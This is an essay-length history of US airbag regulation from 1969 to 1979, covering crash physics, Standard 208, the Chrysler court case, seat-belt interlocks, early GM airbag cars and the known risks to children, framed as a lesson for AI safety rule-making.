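# Mandating Safety Technology Under Uncertainty: The US Fight Over Airbags and Its Lessons for AI

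## Airbags, seat belts and the power to require them

An airbag is a fabric bag, folded into a steering wheel or dashboard, that fills with gas during a crash and keeps a person's head and chest off the hard parts of the car. Since the 1998 model year, US law has required one for the driver and one for the front passenger in every new car. Federal regulators had announced almost thirty years earlier, in 1969, that they were considering the requirement, and carmakers, insurers, Congress and the Supreme Court all influenced what followed. Mueller's *Airbags*, an overview for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, a research body that US car insurers fund), gives government estimates that frontal airbags had saved 70,059 lives through 2019 and that their inflation killed more than 290 people in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008, many of them children. People who write safety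 rules for artificial intelligence face a related problem, since a safeguard can protect most of the people it covers and hurt some of them.

### The second collision

For the first half of the twentieth century, American road safety meant better roads, stricter policing and more careful drivers. The car itself got little attention until a few doctors and engineers began to study what caused the injuries rather than the crashes. *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005), a history that the IIHS supported, tells their story. Albaum had sat on the institute's board and worked for an insurer that backed airbag requirements, and disclaims neutrality. One pioneer, Hugh DeHaven, had survived a plane crash in the First World War and wanted to know why he had survived. DeHaven's project at Cornell's medical school helped the Indiana State Police collect crash data. In 1952 the project reported that most fatal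 rural crashes involved someone thrown from the car, and that doors, steering assemblies and windshields caused most of the deaths among people who stayed inside. DeHaven compared driving without restraints to shipping fragile valuables loose in a container.

Two public health physicians, William Haddon and James Goddard, may have coined the lasting term "second collision" for what happens when a car hits something and the occupant then hits the inside of the car. Decades later, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes US vehicle safety standards, still explained the problem this way. It wrote in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000) that an unbelted person in the front seat keeps moving forward, at up to the car's pre-crash speed, until something stops them.

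The harm from that impact depends largely on how far the body travels while stopping. The average deceleration equals the square of the speed divided by twice the stopping distance. A head that arrives at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) and stops within 5 centimetres decelerates at an average of about 180 times the acceleration of gravity, or 180 g. If it stops over 50 centimetres, the average is about 18 g. Belts and airbags both lengthen the stop and spread the load over more of the body. A belt ties the person to the car, so they slow down with it as its front end crumples. An airbag fills the space that the person would otherwise cross at full speed.

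### Haddon's case for automatic protection

Regulators used the term "passive restraint", and later "automatic restraint", for any device that works without the occupant doing anything. The category includes airbags and automatic belts, which wrap around the occupant when the door closes. It excludes ordinary seat belts because someone has to fasten them.

Haddon, who in 1966 became the first head of the agency that is now NHTSA, almost always preferred passive devices, for a reason drawn from public health. Haddon and Goddard had written in 1962 that health agencies consistently got better results from measures that did not need the public's continued cooperation. In 1967 Senator Norris Cotton asked Haddon whether adding shoulder belts would make people even less willing to buckle up. Haddon defended the shoulder belt as proven, but said the agency would far prefer standards that required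 nothing of the user, citing pasteurized milk and chlorinated water as models.

Later estimates roughly quantify this argument. In frontal crashes, according to Mueller, a lap and shoulder belt alone reduces the risk of death by 50 percent and an airbag alone by 34 percent, each compared with no restraint. So the belt is the better device for anyone who wears it. But if only a fifth of people wear belts, which is about what observers counted in the late 1960s, belts prevent roughly 10 percent of the deaths, while airbags in every car would prevent 34 percent. Belts prevent more deaths than airbags only once about two-thirds of people wear them. These calculations assume that people who wear belts crash as often and as hard as people who don't, which is doubtful. Much of the later fight was about the usage rate, because opponents of an airbag requirement proposed that governments make people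 wear their belts instead.

Haddon supported the passive approach with reservations. In July 1968, at a meeting with carmakers and the supplier Eaton, Yale and Towne, he called it "almost invariably far superior" and ranked it among the highest priorities in road safety. According to Albaum, he also warned at that meeting against forcing an approach into use before anyone had completely evaluated it. He left office in February 1969, before the first airbag proposal.

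The comparison with milk also has a weakness, because an airbag's effect depends on where the person is when it inflates, while pasteurization works the same way however people drink the milk.

### Forty milliseconds

Ford engineers who looked at airbags in 1957 identified time as the main difficulty. The occupant hits the interior about 40 milliseconds after a crash starts, and in that time the system has to detect the crash, determine that it is serious and fill the bag.

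Invention & Technology's *The Rough Road To Air Bags* describes how a typical airbag system detects a crash. Two or more sensors at the front of the car register the deceleration. A separate "safing" sensor, usually in the passenger compartment, guards against false alarms, because current flows to the airbag only when at least one sensor of each kind has closed. This has to happen quickly; in NHTSA's *Advanced Air Bag Inflator and Crash Sensor Testing*, a set of tests that simulated a 30 mph crash on a moving sled, engineers fired the inflator's first stage at 12 milliseconds.

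The current sets off a tiny initiator, much like the primer in a gun cartridge. The initiator ignites a propellant, usually sodium azide, which burns to produce nitrogen. A screen cools the gas and catches the cinders, and the bag bursts through its cover at up to 200 mph, according to HowStuffWorks' *Airbag Inflation*. Thirty milliseconds after inflation begins, a driver's bag holds 2.3 cubic feet of gas, about 65 litres. The driver, still moving forward, sinks into the bag and pushes the nitrogen out through vents. This cushions the driver because the escaping gas carries off energy that would otherwise throw the driver back. Too little gas is also dangerous, because a heavy person can flatten the bag and hit the steering wheel.

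All of this also happens in less severe crashes. According to NHTSA, frontal airbags are usually designed to deploy once a crash is equivalent to hitting a solid wall at 8 to 14 mph. Early airbags had single-stage inflators, which delivered the same power in a crash at that threshold as in one at highway speed, regardless of who the occupant was.

An airbag's force is greatest at the start of inflation, when it hits someone resting against the cover, whereas an adult who sits well back meets the bag after it has spread out and can cushion them. NHTSA distinguishes two ways the bag injures people who are too close. In the "punch-out" effect, the cover strikes the person as the bag breaks out of its housing. In the "membrane" effect, the bag first moulds itself to the person's body and then snaps outward into its full shape. A clinical case report, *Airbag-related chest wall burn as a marker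 of underlying injury*, describes a similar effect in drivers, in which the torso blocks the bag's expansion and the resulting shearing forces can cause injury.

NHTSA advises drivers to keep at least 10 inches between the breastbone and the centre of the airbag cover. Engineers call a person who is too close when the bag inflates "out of position". In 2000, NHTSA reported that the people killed by airbags had been too close to the bag, but shared no particular height, weight, sex or age. Closeness is what causes the injury, but size and age do a lot to determine who ends up close. Short drivers pull the seat forward. A rear-facing infant seat in the front puts the baby's head next to the dashboard, and an unbelted child slides toward the dashboard when the driver brakes.

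A gentler bag would help all of these people, but with the technology of the time it risked protecting a large unbelted man less in a severe crash. A regulator writing a rule to protect either group was therefore also deciding how much protection the other would get.

### What Congress allowed regulators to do

The power to make that choice came from the *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966*, which both houses of Congress passed unanimously and President Johnson signed on September 9. Its definition of motor vehicle safety covers protection from unreasonable risk of both crashes and death or injury "in the event accidents do occur", which made the second collision a federal concern.

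Congress required every standard to be practicable, to meet the need for safer vehicles, and to be worded objectively. An objective standard sets a requirement that a test can measure, so a carmaker can know whether a car passes without depending on an inspector's opinion. "Practicable" was harder to define. The House committee took it to include both technological ability and economic factors. The Senate committee wrote that safety should be the overriding consideration, but it also expected the Secretary in charge to weigh cost, feasibility and lead time. Neither committee's report settled whether regulators could require a device that nobody yet knew how to mass-produce. Albaum finds no clear encouragement in the legislative history for forcing new technology or for preferring passive devices.

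The Secretary also had to consider whether a standard was appropriate "for the particular type of motor vehicle", but Congress did not require the Secretary to consider particular types of occupant.

The Act gave regulators power over manufacturers but no direct power over motorists. A company could not sell a new car that failed a standard, and each violation carried a penalty of up to $1,000, with a ceiling of $400,000 for a related series. The agency could require belts in every new car, but only the states could require people to wear them. This gave officials a reason, apart from Haddon's theory, to favor devices that worked automatically.

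The agency must follow the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make rules, when it issues, changes or revokes a standard. The usual process is notice-and-comment rulemaking. The agency may begin with an advance notice that asks for data. It then publishes a proposed rule, and anyone may comment, including carmakers, insurers and parents. After considering the comments, it publishes a final rule with its reasons. Under the 1966 Act, a standard took effect 180 days to a year later unless the Secretary found good cause for another date. Anyone the standard would harm had 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review it.

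Congress also expected performance standards, which set a result and leave the choice of device to the maker. This approach, one of the few things carmakers and their critics agreed on, let companies compete to find the best design and kept the government from writing a bad one into law. But the first version of Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 208, the rule on protecting occupants in a crash, required a specific device, the seat belt. The agency conceded that medical and engineering research did not yet allow it to write the rule in terms of forces on the body.

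### An average man at 30 mph

Standard 208 later came closer to the ideal. NHTSA's *Standard No. 208; Occupant crash protection* (2016) sets crash performance in terms of the "forces and accelerations" that instruments record on dummies. Its automatic protection provisions call for carmakers to meet the limits "by means that require no action by vehicle occupants". For most of the standard's history, carmakers could comply by installing either airbags or automatic belts.

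The standard centred on the unbelted barrier test. Technicians put instrumented dummies in the front seats, leave the belts off, and run the car straight into a rigid wall at up to 30 mph. The wall absorbs no energy, so the passenger compartment stops abruptly, much as it would in a head-on crash with a similar car. Each dummy represents a man of average size (the 50th percentile adult male). The car passes if the dummy readings stay under set limits, such as 60 g for the chest. The test used unbelted dummies because many people did not wear seat belts. Even in 2000, after belt use had risen a great deal, NHTSA reported that nearly half of all occupants in fatal crashes were unbelted.

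The test is demanding for an airbag, and it meets the statute's requirement for objective terms. It also leaves out a lot, as NHTSA's additions in 2000 show. The agency added dummies of a small woman, a six-year-old, a three-year-old and a one-year-old, because the dummy of an average man could not represent any of them. The original test used only a normally seated dummy, so the agency added tests with a dummy right up against the steering wheel or dashboard. It also added a limit for neck injury and a crash into a deformable barrier that only part of the car's front end hits. In such a crash the car slows more gently at first, and a sensor may fire the bag late, after an unbelted person has already slid forward onto it.

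Before those changes, a carmaker could pass the barrier test with an airbag that would kill a child leaning on the dashboard. NHTSA pointed out in 2000 that the standard had always allowed safer designs, using multi-stage inflators or sensors that switch the bag off for a child. But the test did not distinguish cars with these features from cars without them.

### Averages and subgroups

Effectiveness figures can also mislead, partly because of the baseline they use. Mueller reports that a belt and an airbag together reduce the risk of death in frontal crashes by 61 percent compared with having neither. For a person who already wears a belt, the airbag lowers the risk from 50 percent of the unrestrained level to 39 percent, a reduction of 22 percent.

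Each figure is also an average over everyone in the data, so it can hide harm to a small group. If adults make up nearly all front-seat deaths, a device can reduce the total by a quarter or more while raising the risk for children. This is called subgroup harm, which means net harm to an identifiable group from a measure that benefits the population on average. NHTSA later concluded in a technical report that first-generation frontal airbags had saved thousands of drivers and adult or teenage passengers but had harmed people who were close to the bag when it inflated, "especially infants and children".

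## The first airbag rules and their defeat, 1969 to 1976

Nobody could have produced effectiveness figures for airbags in 1969, because no carmaker sold a car with one. Regulators had a supplier's test results and were increasingly convinced that Americans would not wear seat belts. NHTSA staff wanted the new Secretary of Transportation, John Volpe, to see films of the tests. According to Albaum, they arranged to show the films to an advisory council when he would be present. Volpe had doubted the technology, but by mid-June The New York Times was reporting that he backed it.

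On July 2, 1969, the agency published an advance notice titled "Inflatable Occupant Restraint Systems". It would accept any passive device that gave comparable protection, and it wanted one in new vehicles by January 1, 1972. At a public meeting that August, the NHTSA scientist Robert Carter argued that with a passive system "essentially 100 percent" of people in crashes would be using their restraint. He reported that the worst injury in 40 sled tests with human volunteers had been a bloody nose. Ford's chief body engineer, Stuart Frey, tried to demonstrate an airbag outside the hall, but nothing happened when he pressed the button.

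### Six versions in five years

NHTSA rewrote the requirement repeatedly, and every version gave carmakers more time.

| Notice | Passive protection required | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 1969, advance notice | An airbag or comparable device | January 1, 1972 |
| May 1970, proposal | Every seat of a car, in frontal, side and rollover tests | January 1, 1973 |
| November 1970, final rule | Front seats, then rear seats | July 1, 1973, then July 1, 1974 |
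| March 1971, reissued rule | Front seats in head-on crashes, then every seat in every type of crash | August 15, 1973, then August 15, 1975 |
| October 1971, proposal (final in February 1972) | None yet, if the front belts had an ignition interlock | August 15, 1975 |
| March 1974, proposal | Front seats, in frontal, angled and side crashes | 1977 model year |

The airbag rules were a response to low seat belt use. Douglas Toms, who ran NHTSA from the end of 1969, said in 1970 that 20 to 30 percent of people wore lap belts and about 4 percent wore shoulder belts. IIHS observers watched more than 4,000 drivers of recent cars and found 16 percent wearing belts in large cities and 9 percent in small ones. Advertising and in-car warnings did little to raise these rates. The institute showed belt messages in prime time to half the subscribers of a cable television network and found no significant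 difference in belt use between them and the other half. Drivers whose cars had a warning buzzer and light wore belts 18 percent of the time, against 16 percent for drivers without them.

Requiring people to wear seat belts did work, at least in Australia. After the state of Victoria began to fine people for not wearing them, use in its metropolitan areas rose to 75 percent. But Toms did not think Congress or any state legislature would pass such a law, and for years he was right. At least twelve state legislatures considered bills in 1972, and none passed one.

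NHTSA therefore did not require belts in its November 1970 rule. The agency argued that too few people wore belts to justify their cost, and that belts might interfere with some passive systems. Albaum finds no documentation for these arguments.

### What the carmakers said

General Motors was the most hopeful. Its president, Edward Cole, disliked seat belts and called passive restraints a top priority. In June 1970 the company offered its own schedule. It would install 150,000 airbag systems in the 1973 model year, have capacity for a million in the next, and make them standard by the fall of 1974. Six weeks earlier its engineers had said that proving reliability would take long tests of large numbers of production units, and GM never explained how it could now set a firm date.

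Ford had helped develop the airbag but turned against the rule. Frey told an international conference that a device so dangerous when it fired by accident needed reliability "comparable to space craft". In advertisements in June 1971, Ford argued that airbags were at best as effective as belts that people wore, and that they would cost $100 for the front seat and about another $100 for the rear. NHTSA, relying on suppliers, replied that the true cost was half that. Chrysler said it could not meet the dates and did not know when it could.

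Ford's comparison with belts was reasonable but did not address the four-fifths of people who did not wear them. Ford's concern about reliability was harder to answer because in 1971 there was no fleet of cars with airbags on the road in which to count failures.

### An appeal to the president

On April 27, 1971, Ford's chairman, Henry Ford II, and its president, Lee Iacocca, took their case to Richard Nixon. The Oval Office taping system recorded the meeting, and archivists later transcribed the tape under a court order in a lawsuit against General Motors, according to the Nixon Library's *Automobile Safety and Air Bag Transcript*. In the transcript, which appears in PBS's *Rollover*, Nixon opens by calling his views on consumer and environmental questions "extremely pro-business".

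The visitors talked mostly about money. Iacocca predicted that the Pinto, which then sold for $1,919, would cost closer to $3,000 by 1975, and that Japanese companies would take the market. He complained that nobody in government would discuss costs with him. He also said Ford had removed the explosive charge from its test airbags because no one at the company would volunteer to drive with one. Nixon promised to look into the matter and said he would not judge it "until I hear the other side".

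For what happened next, Albaum cites White House memos and the 1994 sworn testimony of Nixon's adviser John Ehrlichman. Ehrlichman testified that Nixon later told him to order Volpe to stop the airbag regulations. Volpe protested in writing and then in person, without success. In September, after negotiations with the industry, Nixon approved a compromise. Carmakers could postpone passive restraints if they fitted belts with an ignition interlock, which kept the engine from starting until people in the front had buckled up. Volpe brought the new deadline forward from the 1977 models to the 1976 models. Presidential assistant Peter Flanigan told Nixon that the companies would say publicly that they wanted a later date, but had assured him that they found the rule "entirely acceptable".

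Albaum finds no direct evidence that the White House came up with the interlock, which Ford and several suppliers had been promoting for a year. The evidence that Nixon ordered the delay is much stronger, because the memos support Ehrlichman's account. None of this reached the public record. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader asked Volpe to file the White House correspondence in the rulemaking docket, but Volpe refused and a court declined to force him. The notice-and-comment process continued, with meetings and written submissions, after the president had privately settled the main question.

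### Chrysler v. Department of Transportation

Chrysler, Ford, American Motors, Jeep and an association of importers asked a federal appeals court to strike down the rule. General Motors did not join. The challengers first argued that NHTSA could require only devices that were already developed and ready to install.

All three judges rejected this argument in the Sixth Circuit's *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972). Judge John Peck wrote that if the agency had to wait for companies to improve their cars voluntarily, the country would be back where it stood before the 1966 Act. The Act required standards to be "practicable", which the House committee had taken to include technological ability. Peck reasoned that there would be no need to consider ability if standards could only require existing devices. He also read the legislative history as showing that the Act was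 meant to force new technology, since the House committee had rejected the carmakers' efforts to tie standards to the industry's own pace of innovation. Albaum sees no clear encouragement in that history for forcing new technology. Under the ruling, NHTSA could require companies to develop new technology, but it could not demand the impossible or put a manufacturer out of business. If a device still needed work as the deadline approached, the agency should reconsider the date or even abandon the project.

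The judges also left the choice between belts and airbags to NHTSA, because neither was better in every kind of crash and few people wore belts. They examined the airbag's dangers less closely. They said that problems such as the risk to people out of position had been solved or were still being worked on, and that Eaton expected to solve the problem of the airbag's effect on a child standing near the dashboard "in the near future".

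The carmakers won their argument about the test dummy. NHTSA had adopted a dummy specification that the Society of Automotive Engineers had written as a general guide for researchers. It allowed the neck to be anything from very stiff to very flexible, which affected the forces that instruments recorded in the head. It also defined the chest and the construction of the head only loosely. Two dummies that met the specification could give different readings in identical crashes, so a car might pass in the company's laboratory and fail in the government's.

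The 1966 Act required objective standards. Peck took this to mean that a test must produce "identical results when test conditions are exactly duplicated". NHTSA had never claimed that its dummy could achieve this, only that it was the best available. The agency had promised not to penalize a company if the dummies caused the difference between two results, but Peck pointed out that an official would have to decide whether they had, and that Congress had ruled out this kind of personal judgment. The court sent the rule back by two votes to one. NHTSA had to specify a better dummy and then allow reasonable time before passive restraints became compulsory.

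Judge William Miller dissented on this point. He thought "objective" meant only measurable, and that carmakers could refine the test while they developed the device. He warned that the majority's approach would "postpone indefinitely" a technology that could save many lives.

Peck had the better argument about fairness, because engineers cannot design a restraint to meet a limit without knowing what the instrument will read. The delay Miller feared did not have to be long. On August 1, 1973, eight months after the decision and two years before the passive deadline, NHTSA adopted a new dummy that General Motors had helped to develop.

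The ruling also led NHTSA to weaken its requirements for belts with interlocks. In a second case from Ford, about the interlock option, the Sixth Circuit held in February 1973 that NHTSA could not use the rejected dummy to test that option either. The agency then dropped the injury limits for these belts, so carmakers who chose them no longer had to show that a belt kept the forces on a person's head and chest below any particular level.

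### The ignition interlock

NHTSA had rejected interlocks in September 1970, saying they were inconvenient and could cause safety problems. When it proposed them a year later, it cited no research on whether they would work, because none existed. Before the requirement took effect, General Motors, Chrysler and American Motors asked the agency to drop it because they doubted the devices would be reliable. NHTSA replied that their doubts were speculation and that quality control was the manufacturers' job.

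The interlocks arrived on 1974 models and raised belt use. IIHS researchers watched city drivers and found 44 percent wearing both lap and shoulder belts in cars with the interlock, compared with 8 percent in cars with only the buzzer and light. Ford's researchers found 63 percent belt use among drivers of new cars.

Drivers hated the interlocks. By October 1973 NHTSA had received more than 400 letters about them, over 98 percent of them hostile. Many owners disabled the device, often with a mechanic's help. People complained that the government had no business deciding when they could start their cars, and that interlocks malfunctioned and left people stranded. Such a malfunction is a false positive, meaning that the safety system acted against someone who posed no danger. An airbag that fires by mistake is also a false positive, but an interlock could malfunction every time someone turned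 the key.

In August 1974 Representative Louis Wyman proposed to ban the interlock and to guarantee that buyers could always choose belts instead of passive restraints. The House agreed, 339 to 49. The Senate passed a similar motion 64 to 21, but its sponsors then withdrew it for procedural reasons. Safety groups and insurers lobbied to save the passive option, and the final law, which President Gerald Ford signed on October 28, was a compromise. It gave the Department of Transportation 120 days to end the interlock and continuous-buzzer requirements. The department also had to hold public hearings on any rule that required something other than belts and submit the rule to Congress, which would have 60 days to reject it. Later that year Congress abolished bonus payments to states that made belt use compulsory.

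By NHTSA's estimates, the interlock ban strengthened the case for airbags. In August 1974 the agency had forecast that, if every car had them, belts with interlocks would prevent 7,000 deaths a year and airbags with lap belts 15,600. In December, with the interlock gone, it expected belt use to fall to 20 percent and lowered the forecasts to 2,700 and 11,600. Airbags now appeared to save about four times as many lives as belts, up from about twice as many. But any Secretary who acted on these estimates would have to contend with a Congress that had just voted overwhelmingly against a safety device.

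### General Motors' airbag cars

Meanwhile, General Motors was selling airbags. It built 1,000 Chevrolets with them for the 1973 model year, and had planned 100,000 cars for 1974 and a million for 1975. Cole then cut the 1974 figure to 50,000 and the 1975 figure to 100,000, citing the late approval of the new dummy. The company offered airbags as an option on Cadillacs and some Buicks and Oldsmobiles. It sold 10,243 of these cars over the 1974 to 1976 model years and then stopped.

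Opponents of a mandate took this as proof that the public did not want airbags. General Motors surveyed 475 buyers of large Oldsmobiles and found that 68 percent were at least somewhat aware of the option, 11 percent had considered it and 3 percent had bought it. Only 1 percent had a great deal of interest at a price of $300, but about a third did at $100.

Sales depend on more than demand, though. GM offered airbags only on large cars, just as the 1973 oil embargo was driving buyers to small ones. Albert Karr, a Wall Street Journal reporter who tried to buy an airbag car, described dealers who knew little about the device and talked customers out of it. Karr asked Cole, by then retired, whether the company had created a desire for it, and Cole said "No". National Analysts, a consulting firm that NHTSA later hired to study the episode, blamed uncommitted dealers and real consumer worries,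 and found no evidence that the corporation itself lacked commitment. Yet E. M. Estes, GM's president in 1979, admitted on television that the company "didn't really push" the airbag. The Oldsmobile survey also suggests that price mattered a lot, and the price of a few thousand hand-tooled systems is a poor guide to the price of ten million.

Experience with the cars also settled little about safety. By April 1976 officials knew of 89 airbag deployments on the road, in all fleets, in which four people had died. Charles Kahane, a statistician at NHTSA, calculated that this was more deaths than expected if airbags were as effective as the agency had estimated. But chance could produce four deaths even if the long-run average were anywhere from about one to ten. One of the dead was an unrestrained infant lying on the front seat, and in two other cases the crash had destroyed the passenger compartment.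 IIHS researchers compared injuries in airbag crashes with injuries to people wearing lap and shoulder belts, and found a slight advantage for airbags that was not statistically significant.

### Coleman's choice

James Gregory, who had succeeded Toms at NHTSA, called this lack of field data the "Achilles heel" of the case for a mandate. He recommended one anyway in April 1976, starting with drivers in the 1980 model year and adding front passengers two years later. George Eads, a White House economist, had suggested that the government instead pay to put airbags in 500,000 cars a year as an experiment. Gregory thought a large test would cost $50 million and waste years.

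The decision fell to William Coleman, a corporate lawyer whom President Ford had made Secretary of Transportation in 1975. Coleman first postponed it and called another hearing. Nader, in *Why the Delay in Saving Lives*, counted this as the eighth year of delay. On December 6, 1976, a month after Ford lost the presidential election, Coleman announced that he would not require passive restraints and would instead ask carmakers to join a large demonstration of them.

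Coleman turned down the mandate even though he was convinced that airbags worked, that companies could make them at reasonable cost, and that passive restraints would prevent 12,000 deaths a year. He believed that most Americans would not accept them. If he required airbags and the public rebelled, he thought, Congress would overturn the rule, the industry would lose an estimated $600 million, and people would stop trusting safety regulation. He wanted the public to become familiar with airbags before any mandate.

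The interlock made this fear credible. Congress had banned it and could now veto an airbag rule within 60 days. However, the interlock kept a car from starting until the driver buckled up, while most people with an airbag would never notice it.

The polls did not clearly support Coleman either. In 1972 Chrysler reported that 84 percent of people preferred belts and 3 percent airbags, after showing them a list with many disadvantages for airbags and few for belts. A 1971 study for General Motors, which the company did not publish at the time, found that about half preferred airbags. IIHS, which favored a mandate, reported in 1976 that some 80 percent of prospective buyers wanted protection that required no action. These results mostly suited the sponsors. An exception was the poll by the carmakers' own trade association, which wanted compulsory belt use but found that drivers were less likely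 to vote against an airbag law than against a belt law.

Coleman's argument was also partly circular. People could not get used to airbags that nobody sold, and by 1975 the suppliers had stopped production work because they could not count on demand without a mandate. NHTSA estimated in December 1974 that each model year of cars built without airbags would lead to 8,900 more deaths than the same cars built with them. Even if the true number was half that, Coleman was accepting thousands of deaths to avoid a political defeat that might not have happened.

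Coleman said the purpose of the trial was to persuade the public, not to make up for missing data, although the data were very thin and collecting more would have been a better reason for it. NHTSA's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1984) gives the terms of the agreements he reached with four companies in January 1977. General Motors would build 300,000 airbag cars, Ford 140,000, and Mercedes-Benz 900 with an airbag for the driver only. Volkswagen would make at least 125,000 cars with automatic belts between the 1975 and 1980 model years. Buyers would pay about $100 for airbags across the front seat or $50 for the driver's alone, and three insurers promised a 30 percent discount on medical coverage.

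General Motors had reported 44 deployments in 11,000 car-years, or one a year for every 250 cars. At that rate, the 440,900 airbag cars in the trial would have produced roughly 1,800 deployments a year, twenty times as many as officials had data on when Gregory wrote his recommendation. The companies abandoned the trial in June 1977, after Coleman's successor ordered a mandate.

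## What was known about the danger to children before airbags were common

Coleman's trial would have given investigators their first large set of crashes in cars with passenger airbags, including some with a child in the front seat. Without it, the only evidence about the danger to children came from laboratory tests and a fleet of about 12,000 cars.

Eaton began its airbag program in the mid-1960s because an executive, William Carey, wanted to protect children on school buses, according to The Truth About Cars' *Automotive Archaeology*. When children's deaths from airbags became news in the 1990s, Carey said that Eaton's earliest research had found a risk to children who were unbelted or out of position, and that the company had not hidden it from carmakers or regulators.

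At a meeting in August 1969, NHTSA's Robert Carter reported nothing worse than a bloody nose among human volunteers. At the same meeting, General Motors described a test with a dummy of a six-year-old resting against the instrument panel. Albaum recounts that the bag blew the dummy back with lethal force. The following May, Ford's Stuart Frey told an international conference that a standing child whose face was close to the bag might suffer a blow in the fatal range. Ford had changed the bag's design, which seemed to solve this problem but bent the instrument panel more. General Motors told the same conference that it still had to deal with the out-of-position child. It added that its dummies could not measure forces on the neck, so a dummy might produce acceptable readings after a blow that would have broken a child's neck.

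Ford listed out-of-position occupants among the airbag's problems in a newspaper advertisement. Three days later, in June 1971, NHTSA's Office of Crashworthiness gave the agency's first response to the concern, saying that solutions existed. That November, General Motors asked for more time because of what its researchers were learning from their work with baboons.

### Baboons and child dummies

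General Motors paid for experiments at Wayne State University in Detroit that tested airbags on baboons. Patrick and Nyquist (1972), in *Airbag Effects on the Out-of-Position Child*, explained that they studied children because researchers had less data on children's tolerance to impact than on anyone else's. They used baboons because they wanted a primate that weighed about as much as a child. They tied the animals in five positions and inflated airbags against them. Some of the injuries were serious, and the experiments indicated that an airbag could kill.

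This was good evidence that an inflating airbag could kill a small body close to it. It was much weaker evidence about how many children would die. A baboon's skull and neck differ from a child's, so the force that injures one may not injure the other. And because the researchers chose the positions, the experiments could not indicate how often real children would be in them when a bag went off. (Later research identified 13 different positions near the passenger airbag that an unrestrained child might take.)

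At the same Detroit conference in May 1972, however, two General Motors engineers, E. H. Klove and Robert Oglesby, reported favorable results from airbag tests with dummies of three-year-olds, both sitting and standing out of position. They had varied the rate of inflation so that the bag pushed less violently, made it from porous fabric, and designed it to unroll from the lower part of the instrument panel.

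Albaum seems to go too far in describing this as the solution to the problem the baboon tests had revealed. The engineers had found that the danger depended heavily on the bag's design, which was important and encouraging. But to call a dummy's readings safe, they needed to know what a child could survive. Nobody knew this very well, which was why Patrick and Nyquist had turned to animals.

Researchers kept working on the question. In 1974 the Swedish researcher Bertil Aldman and two colleagues presented *Possible effects of airbag inflation on a standing child* at an international meeting on injuries to children. They were worried about the same posture Frey had described four years earlier. In 1982, ten years after the favorable dummy results, a group that included Nyquist and Harold Mertz, a General Motors injury researcher, published tests that compared the effects of several kinds of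 inflating restraint on animals in various positions, at a range of crash severities.

In 1972, Ford built 831 Mercurys with passenger airbags and warned customers about the danger. It put a label on the dashboard reserving the right front seat for healthy people over five feet tall, and wrote in the owner's manual, "Small children should never be allowed to occupy the front passenger compartment." Orlando Weekly quoted both warnings in 1999 from a motion in a lawsuit over the death of a five-year-old girl.

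### Two deaths in a small fleet

By March 1978, according to IIHS's *Background Manual on the Occupant Restraint Issue* (1978), Americans had driven airbag cars about 558 million miles. The bags had deployed in 185 reported crashes, with 267 people in the front seats. The only deaths were the four that officials already knew of in 1976: two people whose passenger compartments were destroyed, a seven-week-old baby, and a driver.

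In his June 1976 account, Coleman did not blame the airbag for either of these deaths. He said emergency braking had thrown the unrestrained baby into the dashboard before the crash. The driver seemed to have been slumped over the steering wheel, unconscious or already dead, when the car hit a tree, and nobody performed an autopsy. In September 1977 Coleman's successor, Brock Adams, told a Senate hearing that no known system could have saved three of the four, although Coleman had said this of only two.

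Later research on airbag injuries attributes two deaths in the General Motors cars to the airbags, and they appear to be the same two. According to this research, braking made an unbelted child slide forward into the bag as it inflated. The unbelted driver was blocking the airbag's cover, and was hit first by the force of the bag bursting out (the punch-out force) and then by the force of it wrapping around the upper body (the membrane force). Both explanations of the baby's death start with braking, but they differ on whether the dashboard or the airbag caused the fatal injury, which would have been hard to establish afterwards.

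Mertz (1988), in *Restraint Performance of the 1973-76 GM Air Cushion Restraint System*, reviewed the crashes in which someone in a car with this system had suffered a serious injury or worse. Many were minor or moderate frontal crashes that had left the passenger compartment undamaged. Tests with dummies and animals indicated that an inflating bag could have caused such injuries in a person close to it. Mertz estimated that airbags might prevent half of all serious injuries in frontal crashes, but only if engineers could design a bag that restrained people sitting normally without seriously injuring those out of position.

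The fleet was far too small to show how often airbags would kill children. If each of the 185 cars had a driver, there were only 82 front-seat passengers, of all ages. If 20 of them were children and the airbag killed the baby, that one death would be statistically compatible with a true risk of anywhere from about 0.1 percent to 25 percent per deployment. If the dashboard killed the baby instead, the true risk from the airbag could still be as high as about 15 percent.

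Finding Mertz's pattern, however, did not require a large fleet. Serious injuries in mild crashes where the car kept its shape are a good reason to suspect the restraint. Mertz published this review twelve years after General Motors built the last of the cars.

### What officials and advocates said

When Coleman reopened the question of a mandate in 1976, he listed the airbag's "suspected hazards" among the objections of "opponents of the air bag", along with cost and freedom of choice. His statement is held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library.

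The airbag's supporters were confident that engineers had dealt with these hazards. William Haddon, by then president of the IIHS, told Adams in April 1977 that the alleged side effects had turned out to be "either nonexistent or removable". Haddon also argued for the mandate on behalf of children, who have no say in which car their family buys. On July 5, five days after Adams ordered passive restraints, Ralph Nader demonstrated an airbag simulator on an unbelted three-year-old at a press conference. The simulator could not reproduce the braking that throws a child toward the dashboard. A photograph of the demonstration appears on Science Serving Society, a website of the former General Motors researcher and airbag critic Leonard Evans.

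Adams's department estimated that the 1977 rule would save 9,000 lives a year, a total for all ages with no separate forecast of how many children airbags might kill. Nader wrote around 1989 that the department had declared the problem of out-of-position passengers solved in the late 1970s, after long consultations and a review of the carmakers' data. Congress heard little about this problem. The IIHS published a digest answering ten claims that opponents made around the 1977 hearings. The claims included poisonous propellant, high prices and lost freedom, but not injuries to children.

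At least one group of researchers tried to weigh the risk by combining observations of where children rode in cars with tests of how braking moved them. They concluded that airbags would, on balance, give substantial protection to children who were otherwise unrestrained. This conclusion was also about the average effect, so it could be true even if airbags killed some of those children.

A more neutral warning came in July 1979 from the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Its report *Passive Restraints for Automobile Occupants* said that tests pointed to a potential danger for out-of-position occupants. It also found too little data from the road to estimate reliably how well airbags worked, and urged the government to evaluate actual experience.

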